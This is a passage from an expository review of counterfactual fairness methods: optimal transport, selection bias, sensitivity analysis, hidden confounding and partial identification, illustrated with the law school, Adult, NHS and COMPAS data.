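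De Lara proposes making the choice explicit. The modeller first fits the distribution of outcomes under each value of the cause and can check the fit against data. The modeller then chooses how a person's ranks in the different distributions relate to one another, and changing this choice doesn't affect the fitted distributions. The choice can be as simple as a value for the correlation ρ in Silva's example, and a school could report its predictor's unfairness for several values of ρ to show how much the unfairness depends on the assumption.

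### Optimal transport

With several features, there is no single ranking of people. A person could be high in one feature and low in another, and matching percentiles feature by feature can produce unlikely combinations. De Lara and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which pairs the members of one group with those of the other so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. They treat each person's partner as the twin. With a single continuous feature, this pairing is the same as matching percentiles.

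They tried it on the body measurements of 260 women and 247 men. For a man who weighs 80 kg and is 190 cm tall, the estimated female twin weighs 59 kg and is 177 cm tall. They also estimated a map from Black to white law students, using 800 students from each group. The map's twins largely resembled those of the additive model but stayed close to the real distribution of white students. Students with unusual scores, however, got poor matches.

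De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport recovers the true twins if the model is invertible, A satisfies relative exogeneity, the features have a density and finite variances, and the true map from people to twins is the gradient of a convex function. Linear additive models always meet the last condition, because their map adds the same constants to everyone's features. Some models in which A rescales the noise meet it too.

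Additive noise alone is not enough. De Lara and colleagues give a counterexample:

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = AX_1^2 + U_2$$

When $A$ changes from 0 to 1, a person at $(x_1, x_2)$ has a counterfactual twin at $(x_1, x_2 + x_1^2)$. Optimal transport uses a gradient map, in which $x_1$ must affect the twin's second feature exactly as much as $x_2$ affects the twin's first. Here $x_1$ affects the second feature but $x_2$ does not affect the first, so optimal transport gives the wrong twins. Additive noise and optimal transport agree for linear models, but a modeller may have to choose between them for nonlinear ones.

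Optimal transport can handle categories, because it can match a person with several partners, each with some probability. But outside the linear case, the pairing can depend on the units of measurement. If we measure college grades on a scale of 100 instead of 4, differences in grades count for more in the distance, and the pairing may change.

Optimal transport pairs people as closely as possible, which also minimises some measures of unfairness. Suppose a predictor simply equals X, and its score is the average squared difference between a person and their twin. If $X = 2A + U$ and U has variance 1, optimal transport gives a score of 4, while pairing people in reverse rank order gives 8. With one feature, no pairing gives a lower score than optimal transport, so an auditor who uses it assumes the pairing most favourable to such a predictor.

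### Neural generators and recent comparisons

Neural networks can fit more complicated relationships between many features. Some are invertible, so they give each person one twin. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) does not require invertibility. One network generates features from A and noise, and another draws plausible noise for a person from their record, so the method also works for categorical features. The data usually do not determine the twins, so the method adds a penalty that keeps each twin close to the real person. Like optimal transport, this favors close twins, so the same concern applies.

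Kher and colleagues also criticise the usual fairness score, the squared difference between predictions, and compare whole distributions of predictions instead. When twins are random, two independent draws from the same distribution will differ, so the squared difference is positive even for a predictor that meets the definition exactly.

More flexible noise does not always give better counterfactuals in practice. Han and colleagues tested CAFE, which they trained only on simulated models with additive noise, on three simulated datasets with binary or categorical variables. They compared it with seven other methods, four of which are shown here. The figures are the square root of the average squared error in each individual's counterfactual outcome:

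| Method | Noise it assumes | Large backdoor, binary treatment | Mixed confounding | Mixed Simpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume that nothing changes | none | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DECI | additive | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| DiBS | additive | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| CAREFL | location-scale | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| CausalNF | general invertible | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| CAFE | additive | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

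CAFE had the lowest error on all three datasets, and the two methods with more flexible noise did no better than assuming that nothing changes. But Han and colleagues gave none of the methods the true causal graph, so a method could fail by inferring the wrong one. The results therefore don't show that the form of the noise hardly matters. CAREFL's scores equal those of the simplest baseline, as one would expect if it had found no path from the cause to the outcome. Errors in the graph are a smaller problem in fairness work, where people usually supply it. The simulator also has to fix a rule for how the same noise selects a category under different causes, and no real data could confirm that rule.

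*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines how inaccurate twins affect fairness. Conformal prediction outputs a set of likely answers instead of a single one, and the paper measures how much the sets for a person and their twin differ. Adding more random noise to the twins increased this difference for every method, on both simulated data and the law school data, but the fair methods still did better than ordinary conformal prediction at every noise level. This is reassuring about random errors, which can partly cancel out, but a wrong noise model produces systematic errors. Under unequal spread, for instance, everyone with A = 1 who is above their group's average gets an additive twin that is too high, and everyone below it gets one that is too low.

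### Bounds instead of a twin

A modeller who doesn't want to assume that people keep their rank can calculate the range of unfairness that the data allow. Suppose that a lender approves everyone who has a job, with 60% of men and 40% of women employed as before, and that sex is independent of the noise. Let q be the share of people who would have a job both as a man and as a woman. The data fix only the two totals, so q can be anything from 0 to 40%. The share of people who would get a different decision as the other sex is

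$$(0.6 - q) + (0.4 - q) = 1 - 2q$$

which lies between 20% and 100%. The lower end is what we get if people keep their rank. The lender therefore treats at least a fifth of people unfairly, whatever form the noise takes.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* automates such calculations for categorical data. It first finds the causal graphs compatible with the data and drops those that contradict expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, it repeatedly samples noise distributions and equations that could have produced the data, computes the unfairness each combination implies, and pools the results into an interval. The equations can take any form because a categorical variable has only finitely many possible responses to its causes.

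The paper applies this to the risk scores that the COMPAS software assigns to defendants. It finds that being old instead of young directly lowers the score. It also finds a positive "spurious" effect for African-American defendants, meaning that their scores are higher because of factors that are associated with race but not caused by it (the paper's example is birthplace).

A fairness claim based on bounds covers every model that the data allow. Suppose again that $X = 2A + U$, where U is normal with variance 1, but that we know only the distribution of X in each group. For a predictor equal to X, the average squared difference between a person and their twin is between 4 and 8, so the predictor is certainly unfair. For a predictor equal to the residual, the difference is between 0 and 4, so we can't tell whether the predictor is fair. Bounds can show that a predictor that uses the descendants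 of A is unfair, but they can seldom show that one is fair. A school that needs a guarantee still has to defend an assumption about ranks.

### Redrawing the noise

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* instead changes the counterfactual question by keeping a student's ability, V, fixed and redrawing the remaining noise. The paper's example of such noise is a distracting neighbour who affects how much homework a student completes. There is no reason the same neighbour should be present in a world where the student has a different gender.

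With redrawing, we don't need to know how luck in one world relates to luck in the other. Fairness then amounts to demographic parity within each level of ability, so if we know V, we can check it on real data, unlike a claim about individual twins.

The most accurate predictor that meets this standard nevertheless uses ranks. It finds the percentile of a student's unrestricted prediction among members of her group with the same ability, looks up the unrestricted prediction at that percentile in every group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. Suppose there are two equally large groups and, at her level of ability, unrestricted predictions are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in her group, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the other. If her unrestricted prediction is 8, she is one standard deviation above her group's mean. The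 corresponding value in the other group is 4, so her fair prediction is the average of 8 and 4, which is 6. The ranks only keep the prediction accurate, and fairness does not depend on whether her twin would really have had the same rank.

In exchange, the standard gives individuals a weaker guarantee. A woman can receive a low prediction because of bad luck while most equally able men receive higher ones, and the predictor still counts as fair if predictions for equally able women and men have the same distribution. Among people of equal ability, a predictor could even give higher predictions to luckier men and unluckier women, as long as the two distributions match.

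The standard therefore depends heavily on what we include in V. It is ordinary demographic parity if V is empty. If V contains all the noise, there is none left to redraw, and we face the whole question of ranks again. The paper also assumes that the function that recovers V from a student's record is known. In practice, modellers have to estimate that function, and those who do so by subtracting fitted values are again assuming additive noise.

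The method also needs a lot of data, because it sorts people into levels of V and estimates each group's distribution within each level. The guaranteed limit on the estimated predictor's unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people. The larger version of the law school data has about 1,340 African-American students, or an average of 67 per level if ability is split into 20 levels. The method uses half of those to estimate a student's percentile and the other half to look up the prediction at that percentile.

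## When selection or hidden causes tie the sensitive variable to the noise

Most of the noise models in the last section, additive or not, require the noise to be independent of A. Selection can break this independence even for a trait such as birth sex, which chance assigns, because a dataset contains only the people who applied, enrolled or earned a wage. If A affects who does so, the noise can depend on A in the data even though the two were independent at birth. A hidden common cause of A and the features has a similar effect, and neither problem necessarily shows up in the residuals.

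### A sample that people have to get into

Suppose that a coin flip at birth sets A to 0 or 1, and that

$$X = 2A + U$$

where U is 0, 2 or 4 with equal chances, whatever A is. Only people with X of at least 4 enter the dataset, perhaps because a law school turns everyone else away.

| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values of X in the whole population | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Values of X in the dataset | 4, 6 | 4 |
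| Noise in the dataset | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Average noise in the dataset | 3 | 4 |
| Average X in the dataset | 5 | 4 |

A regression of X on A gives an effect of 5 − 4 = 1, but the true effect is 2. People with A = 0 need higher noise values to be selected, which hides half of their disadvantage.

These numbers fit well with Fawkes and colleagues' example of a disabled applicant who has to be exceptional to apply at all. Let A = 0 stand for the disability. A disabled applicant in the dataset has X = 4 and U = 4, the highest noise value. Without the disability she would have X = 6, the top score. The regression adds only 1, so it estimates her score without the disability as 5, the average of the applicants who don't have it. Her residual is 0 but would be 1 without the disability, so a predictor based on residuals rates her lower than it would if she were not disabled.

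A predictor that used U itself would give 4 to both of them. It would also average 4 among the disabled applicants in the dataset and 3 among the others, so it would violate demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove more generally that the truly fair predictors all satisfy parity in a selected sample only if ignorability holds within that sample. The parity test that *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* justifies for models without hidden common causes would therefore reject the fair predictor in a sample like this one.

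In this example, a careful modeller might notice that the residuals vary in one group and not in the other. This difference disappears if U instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Among people whose U exceeds a threshold, the excess then has the same distribution whatever the threshold, so X has exactly the same distribution in both groups of the dataset. The regression finds no effect of A and the residuals pass every test, although A shifts everyone's X by 2. The only trace left in the dataset is that people with A = 1 outnumber the others by about 7.4 to 1, even though the two groups were equally common at birth.

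### What selection would have to be like

Write S = 1 for the people in the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues start from a favourable assumption, that in a country's whole population the noise is independent and A has no causes that matter. They make it only for birth sex, and not for race, for the reasons given earlier. They then ask when a model with independent noise, fitted to the people with S = 1, can have the right counterfactuals. The answer is that some such model can if and only if

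$$X_{A\leftarrow a} \perp A \mid S=1 \quad \text{for every } a$$

which is ignorability within the dataset. Every model of this kind implies ignorability, so none can reproduce counterfactuals that violate it. For the other direction, the proof builds a suitable model by letting a person's noise be the full list of features they would have under each value of A. This shows only that some model is right. An additive one could still be wrong.

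The condition is easier to judge as a statement about who gets in. Let $s_a$ be the share of group a that gets into the dataset. Among the people in group a with features x, let $q_a(x)$ be the share who get in and $q_{a'}(x)$ the share who would get in with A = a′. Then ignorability within the dataset is equivalent to

$$\frac{q_a(x)}{s_a} = \frac{q_{a'}(x)}{s_{a'}}$$

for all a and a′ and every x that occurs in group a. A may change people's chances of getting in, but it has to multiply everyone's chance by the same factor.

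In the example, a third of the people with A = 0 get in and two thirds of those with A = 1 do, so the factor going from 0 to 1 would have to be 2. It isn't, because a person with U = 4 gets in either way and a person with U = 2 gets in only with A = 1.

Now suppose the school admits the top third of each group, with a threshold of 6 for A = 1 and 4 for A = 0. Everyone admitted has U = 4 and a factor of 1, and the regression finds the true effect, 6 − 4 = 2. Fawkes and colleagues liken the condition to a scaled version of counterfactual fairness. A modeller who wants to learn a fair predictor from independent noise therefore needs data from a selection process that was already close to fair.

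### A bound that data can violate

No share exceeds 1, so $q_{a'}(x)$ is at most 1. Ignorability within the dataset therefore requires

$$q_a(x) \;\le\; \frac{s_a}{s_{a'}} = \frac{d_a/p_a}{d_{a'}/p_{a'}}$$

Here $d_a$ is group $a$'s share of the dataset and $p_a$ is its share of the population, both easy to look up. If the chance of being in the dataset exceeds this limit for some kind of person in group $a$, no model in which the noise is independent and the sensitive variable has no causes gives the right counterfactuals.

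When the threshold is 4 for everybody, people with A = 0 make up one third of the dataset and half of the population, so the limit on their probability of being in the dataset is 1/2. A person with A = 0 and X = 4 violates this limit because their probability is 1. In the exponential case, the limit is about 0.14 and the same kind of person violates it, so the head count reveals a problem that doesn't show up in the residuals.

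Fawkes and colleagues compute the limit for women in three standard datasets, using World Bank figures for the population:

| Dataset | Women in the dataset | Women in the population | Limit | Known to be violated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 | Yes |
| Law school | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.789 | No |
| German Credit | 31% | 51.6% | 0.421 | No |

Their main table lists 0.753 for the law school data, but the shares in their appendix give 0.789. German Credit covers 1,000 bank customers who applied for loans.

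The result for Adult can be proved. Its compilers took records from the 1994 US census database and kept everyone who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman in the database who meets the rules is therefore in the dataset with probability 1. Overall, women are only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in Adult. If A multiplied everyone's chance of inclusion by the same factor, this woman would have had a 210% chance of being included as a man, which is impossible.

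Adult has only 48,842 records, so "probability 1" in the proof means certain for anyone in the census database, and the proof treats that database as representative of the country. It also assumes that birth sex is independent of the noise in the whole population. Fawkes and colleagues reply that somebody who doubts this has even less reason to assume independence in a selected part of the population. That seems right, although a dependence at birth could in principle cancel one caused by selection.

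We can't tell from this result how wrong the counterfactuals are, but it affects several experiments described earlier. Ehyaei and colleagues, for instance, scored predictors on Adult using twins from a model in which the noise is independent and sex has no causes. If A means birth sex, that model can't get every twin right.

The bound is uninformative for the law school data because it probably could not be violated in the original file. Only 27,478 of about 40,000 entrants both answered the questionnaire and released their records, so even a woman who was certain to enrol had roughly a 69% chance of being included, if willingness to take part did not vary much with grades. Fawkes and colleagues warn that satisfying the bound is not good evidence for independent noise, because a dependence can easily be too mild to violate it.

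### Three ways to justify the assumption

The case against independent noise in the law school data is therefore an argument from causes. Fawkes and colleagues hold that anyone who assumes independent noise should defend one of three claims:

1. There is no selection. A census of the whole population would qualify.
2. Selection does not depend on A and the features in a way that ties A to the noise. A random sample would qualify.
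3. Selection does depend on them in such a way, but the effects balance exactly, as the condition on selection requires.

The second claim doesn't require simple random sampling. If a researcher deliberately samples more women than men but chooses at random within each group, every woman's probability changes by the same factor and no harm follows.

The third claim conflicts with faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if all its independences come from missing arrows rather than from effects that cancel. Some philosophers of science point out that cancellation can be deliberate, as in self-regulating biological systems or policy decisions. The school that admits the top third of each group has such a policy, but few real institutions select people so precisely.

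Law students are a subset of the population, so the first claim fails. Grades and test scores affect who applies, so the second fails too. Only exact balancing remains, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect it. They also point to the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female, and so would have had no college average. Yet a model with independent noise would give each of these men a female counterpart who resembled one of the few women who did go.

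This makes exact independence very hard to believe, but it is weaker than the proof for Adult, and a small dependence might change few predictions. Selection can hide an effect completely, as the exponential example shows, and the women who reached law school in 1991 may have had to overcome more than the men. The weak effects of sex on grades and test scores that Kusner and colleagues found are therefore not reassuring.

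The fitted twins might be correct answers to a different question, and Fawkes and colleagues consider two candidates. In one, the twin might be the person as she would have been, given that she would have entered the dataset in either case. But nobody can tell which people would have entered in both cases. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients die of other causes during a three-year trial, because they can't identify the patients who would have survived under both treatments. In the example above, we know that the people with U = 4 would enter either way only because we wrote the equation.

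Alternatively, the twin might be the same applicant with a different sex at the moment she applies. Her grades and test score are already fixed by then, so we would get the right counterfactual by changing only the entry for sex in her file, as an ordinary test for direct discrimination does.

### How common selection is, and what can be done about it

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 fairness benchmark datasets that concern a concrete decision and found selection bias in 85% of them. They also observed that the sensitive variable almost always has some effect on who is included in a dataset.

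They therefore ask how wrong a fairness measure could be in a wider population, given the share of missing people, P(S = 0). The modeller draws a causal graph that includes S, fixes this share, and uses a solver to find the largest and smallest values of the measure across all causal models that fit the data. The method requires A, the outcome and the prediction to take a limited number of values, but it doesn't need the other features.

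Demographic parity turned out to be the most robust measure. To see why this is plausible, suppose that a predictor accepts equal shares of both groups in the data, and that 5% of each group is missing. Even if it accepted all the missing people in one group and none in the other, the gap in the whole population would be only 5 percentage points. Measures that compare people with the same outcome can change much more, because the missing people may make up a large part of a small comparison group. When 5% of people were missing and 5% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, the upper bound on unfairness reached the highest possible value for a predictor trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds.

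The modeller also has to decide which population matters. At a minimum, it should include everyone to whom the predictor will apply, so a school that trains on enrolled students should also consider its other applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* gives a reason to look beyond applicants too. If a company has a reputation for not hiring women, few women apply, and those who do may be unusual. The company's past discrimination can then make it look fair when only its applicants are counted.

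Researchers can sometimes undo the effects of selection. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a treatment's average effect in the whole population from a selected sample. The motivating example is biobanks, whose volunteers are healthier and better off than the population they are meant to represent. The conditions restrict how treatment and selection can depend on other variables, and are weaker than those in earlier general results.

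Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, so knowing an average effect is normally not enough. With additive noise and a single feature, however, A moves everyone by the same amount, so the average effect is also the distance between each person and their twin. In the example, learning that the average effect is 2 would be enough. A modeller willing to defend additive noise could therefore use such results, provided that the conditions hold for the way people entered the data.

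### A sensitivity analysis for hidden causes

Selection ties A to the noise through something that both affect, while a hidden common cause, such as the unrecorded C in the earlier example, ties them together by affecting both. Researchers usually respond to hidden causes with a sensitivity analysis, a method that goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They assume a hidden cause of a certain strength, recompute the result, and repeat this for stronger and weaker causes. Experts then judge whether a cause strong enough to overturn the result is plausible.

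Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this idea to counterfactual fairness with additive noise. On the law school data, with race as A, the college average G and the LSAT score L, the procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the modeller's own equations for G and L (Model A), assuming that the two noise terms are independent, and compute everybody's residuals $\hat\epsilon$.
2. Train a predictor f of first-year grades that uses only these residuals.
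3. Fit a rival, Model B, which has equations of the same form but noise terms with a fixed correlation p.
4. Treat Model B as the truth, and use it to compute each student's noise and twin.
5. Run the twins through the equations of Model A, as a school would if they applied, to get their residuals $\hat\epsilon'$.
6. Compare the predictions for students and twins.

The measure of counterfactual unfairness is the average squared difference:

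$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(\hat\epsilon_i) - f(\hat\epsilon'_i)\big)^2$$

If Model A is right, a student and their twin have the same residuals and the measure is zero. Usually p can't be determined from the data, so the procedure fixes it in step 3. The remaining coefficients of Model B can then be estimated.

The modeller sets $p_{\max}$, the largest correlation worth considering. Alternatively, the modeller can choose an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest $p_{\max}$ at which unfairness can reach that level. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest comparing the unfairness with that of a predictor that ignores the causal graph.

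On the law school data, the procedure produced the curve described earlier, with a jump near p = 0 and a final climb near p = 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the misfit behind the jump matters less at larger p, and that the fitted coefficients may grow or shrink rapidly near p = 1. Unfairness is also lower for negative correlations than for positive ones, which they regard as a peculiarity of these data.

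### The NHS staff survey

The second dataset comes from the 2014 staff survey of the National Health Service (NHS) in Britain. Employees rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Kilbertus and colleagues averaged related answers into scores for satisfaction with the organisation (O), with managers (M) and with the job (J), and used these to predict overall health. Race is again the sensitive variable, and the equations form a chain:

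$$O = f_O(A) + U_O, \qquad M = f_M(A, O) + U_M, \qquad J = f_J(A, O, M) + U_J$$

Three noise terms have three correlations, and a grid search over them quickly becomes impractical as features are added. We also can't simply set every correlation to the budget, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if $U_J$ has correlation p with each of the other two noise terms, and those two are uncorrelated with each other, p can't exceed 0.71. With nine other noise terms, the limit falls to 0.33.

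Kilbertus and colleagues instead use an algorithm that adjusts the correlations step by step to increase unfairness, while a smooth function keeps each one within the budget. They note that this does not guarantee a valid set of correlations.

The result resembles the law school curve. Worst-case unfairness rises at small budgets, levels off, and increases slightly at the end. It stays below the scores of an ordinary predictor and of one that leaves out race, although, as before, those scores are not directly comparable. Kilbertus and colleagues give no separate explanation for the shape, but part of it follows from how the budget is defined. A larger budget includes every option of a smaller one, so the worst case can level off but cannot fall if the search works properly.

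### What the curves leave out

In both experiments, Kilbertus and colleagues vary only the correlations among the features' noise terms. As shown earlier, these correlations are harmless if the regressions are flexible enough. No version of Model B contains a hidden cause that race shares with grades or job satisfaction. The low curves are therefore weak evidence of robustness, and they have no bearing on the worry that family wealth differs between racial groups.

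The method is more useful for path-specific standards, where a correlation between the noise in grades and the noise in test scores changes the answer. Kilbertus and colleagues sketch an extension to these standards in an appendix. Their predictor uses the raw value of a feature on an acceptable path, but only the noise of a feature on an unfair path.

One can draw a simple curve by hand for dependence between race and the noise. Suppose the prediction for the law school applicant with an LSAT score of 33 is just her residual, 3.6. The data determine the gap between the group averages, 8.1 points, but not how much of it race causes.

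| Points that race causes | Extra average noise of white students | Her white twin's score | Twin's residual | Squared difference in prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −1.9 | 43.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 8.1 | 0 | 41.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 38.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 8.1 | 33.0 | −4.5 | 65.6 |

Every row fits the group averages equally well, and the school's predictor is the same in all of them. The second row still applies if the correlation between the noise in grades and the noise in test scores changes, at least with linear equations and enough data, because the total effect of race stays at 8.1 points.

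The first row shows what selection might do. If Black students had to overcome more to reach law school, those who got there would have higher noise values than their white classmates, and the effect of race would be larger than the observed gap. Hidden family wealth has the opposite effect, as in the lower rows. The two could cancel out, but a school couldn't tell from the scores whether they do.

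### Letting A depend on the hidden cause

Later methods do allow A to share hidden causes with other variables. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, consider hidden causes that link A to the outcome, to the features that A affects, or to recorded causes of A. Their method does not assume additive noise. It bounds the size of three parts of the gap between groups: a direct effect of A, an indirect effect through other features, and a spurious effect, which is an association that A does not cause. It does not bound the difference between a person and their twin.

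The strength of the hidden cause enters through a number Γ of at least 1. Let Z be the recorded causes, U the hidden one, and p the share of people in group a among those with Z = z. The method assumes that

$$\frac{1}{(1-\Gamma)p+\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(U=u \mid Z=z, A=a)}{P(U=u \mid Z=z, do(A=a))} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\Gamma^{-1})p+\Gamma^{-1}}$$

The ratio in the middle compares learning that someone belongs to group a with assigning them to it. If Γ = 1, the ratio must be 1 and there is no hidden confounding. More generally, Γ limits how much knowing the hidden cause can multiply the odds that a person belongs to a group. In the earlier example with the unrecorded C, half of all people have A = 1, compared with 80% of those with C = 1. The odds go from 1 to 4, so that example needs Γ = 4.

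Schröder and colleagues first rewrite each of the three effects in terms of simpler ones that involve a single intervention, then find the highest and lowest values Γ allows. Their bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower interval would cover every model consistent with Γ. They also train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case of each effect below a limit the user chooses.

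They compared this network with two others on simulated data containing a hidden cause. One of these ignored fairness, and the other was trained for fairness on the assumption that nothing is hidden. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds over five runs:

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
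| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Training for fairness at all accounts for most of the improvement in the indirect effect. Allowing for the hidden cause mainly reduces the direct effect, from about 0.05 to nearly zero. I would not put much weight on the exact size of this reduction, because there were only five runs and the second network's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05. In other simulations, the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough. This condition is the main weakness in practice, because the user has to choose Γ from knowledge of the subject or by a rule of thumb.

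Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates, with race as the sensitive variable. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true effects, so the experiment shows how the method behaves but doesn't confirm that its predictions are fair.

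### A risk score that passes because of hidden causes

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* dispenses with Γ. It allows hidden causes of any strength, as long as they agree with the graph and the data, and so its intervals can be wide. In its study of COMPAS, every variable takes two values, and the outcome is a risk score above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. For women, it estimates how the probability of a high score would change if they had been men:

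| Charge and earlier offences | Change in probability (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Misdemeanour, at most two | +8 to +47 points |
| Felony, at most two | −6 to +31 points |
| Misdemeanour, more than two | −36 to +7 points |
| Felony, more than two | −41 to −2 points |

Two of the intervals exclude zero; one lies above it and the other below. According to these estimates, the score is not counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but averaging over all women could easily hide this.

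The analysis of race depends heavily on assumptions about hidden causes. African-American defendants are about 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high COMPAS score. In the study's final causal graph, race affects neither the score nor any of its causes. Under that graph, the whole gap is spurious, with an interval of 23 to 28 points, and COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by Kusner and colleagues' definition.

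This result depends entirely on the arrows missing from the causal graph. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of who lives there, race can affect a person's criminal record, which affects the score. With an arrow from race to the record, part of the same gap could count as an effect of race, and the score could fail the test on the same data.

Despite this result, the study argues that a spurious effect should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody knows all the variables behind the association. It gives a defendant's zip code as an example of such a variable.
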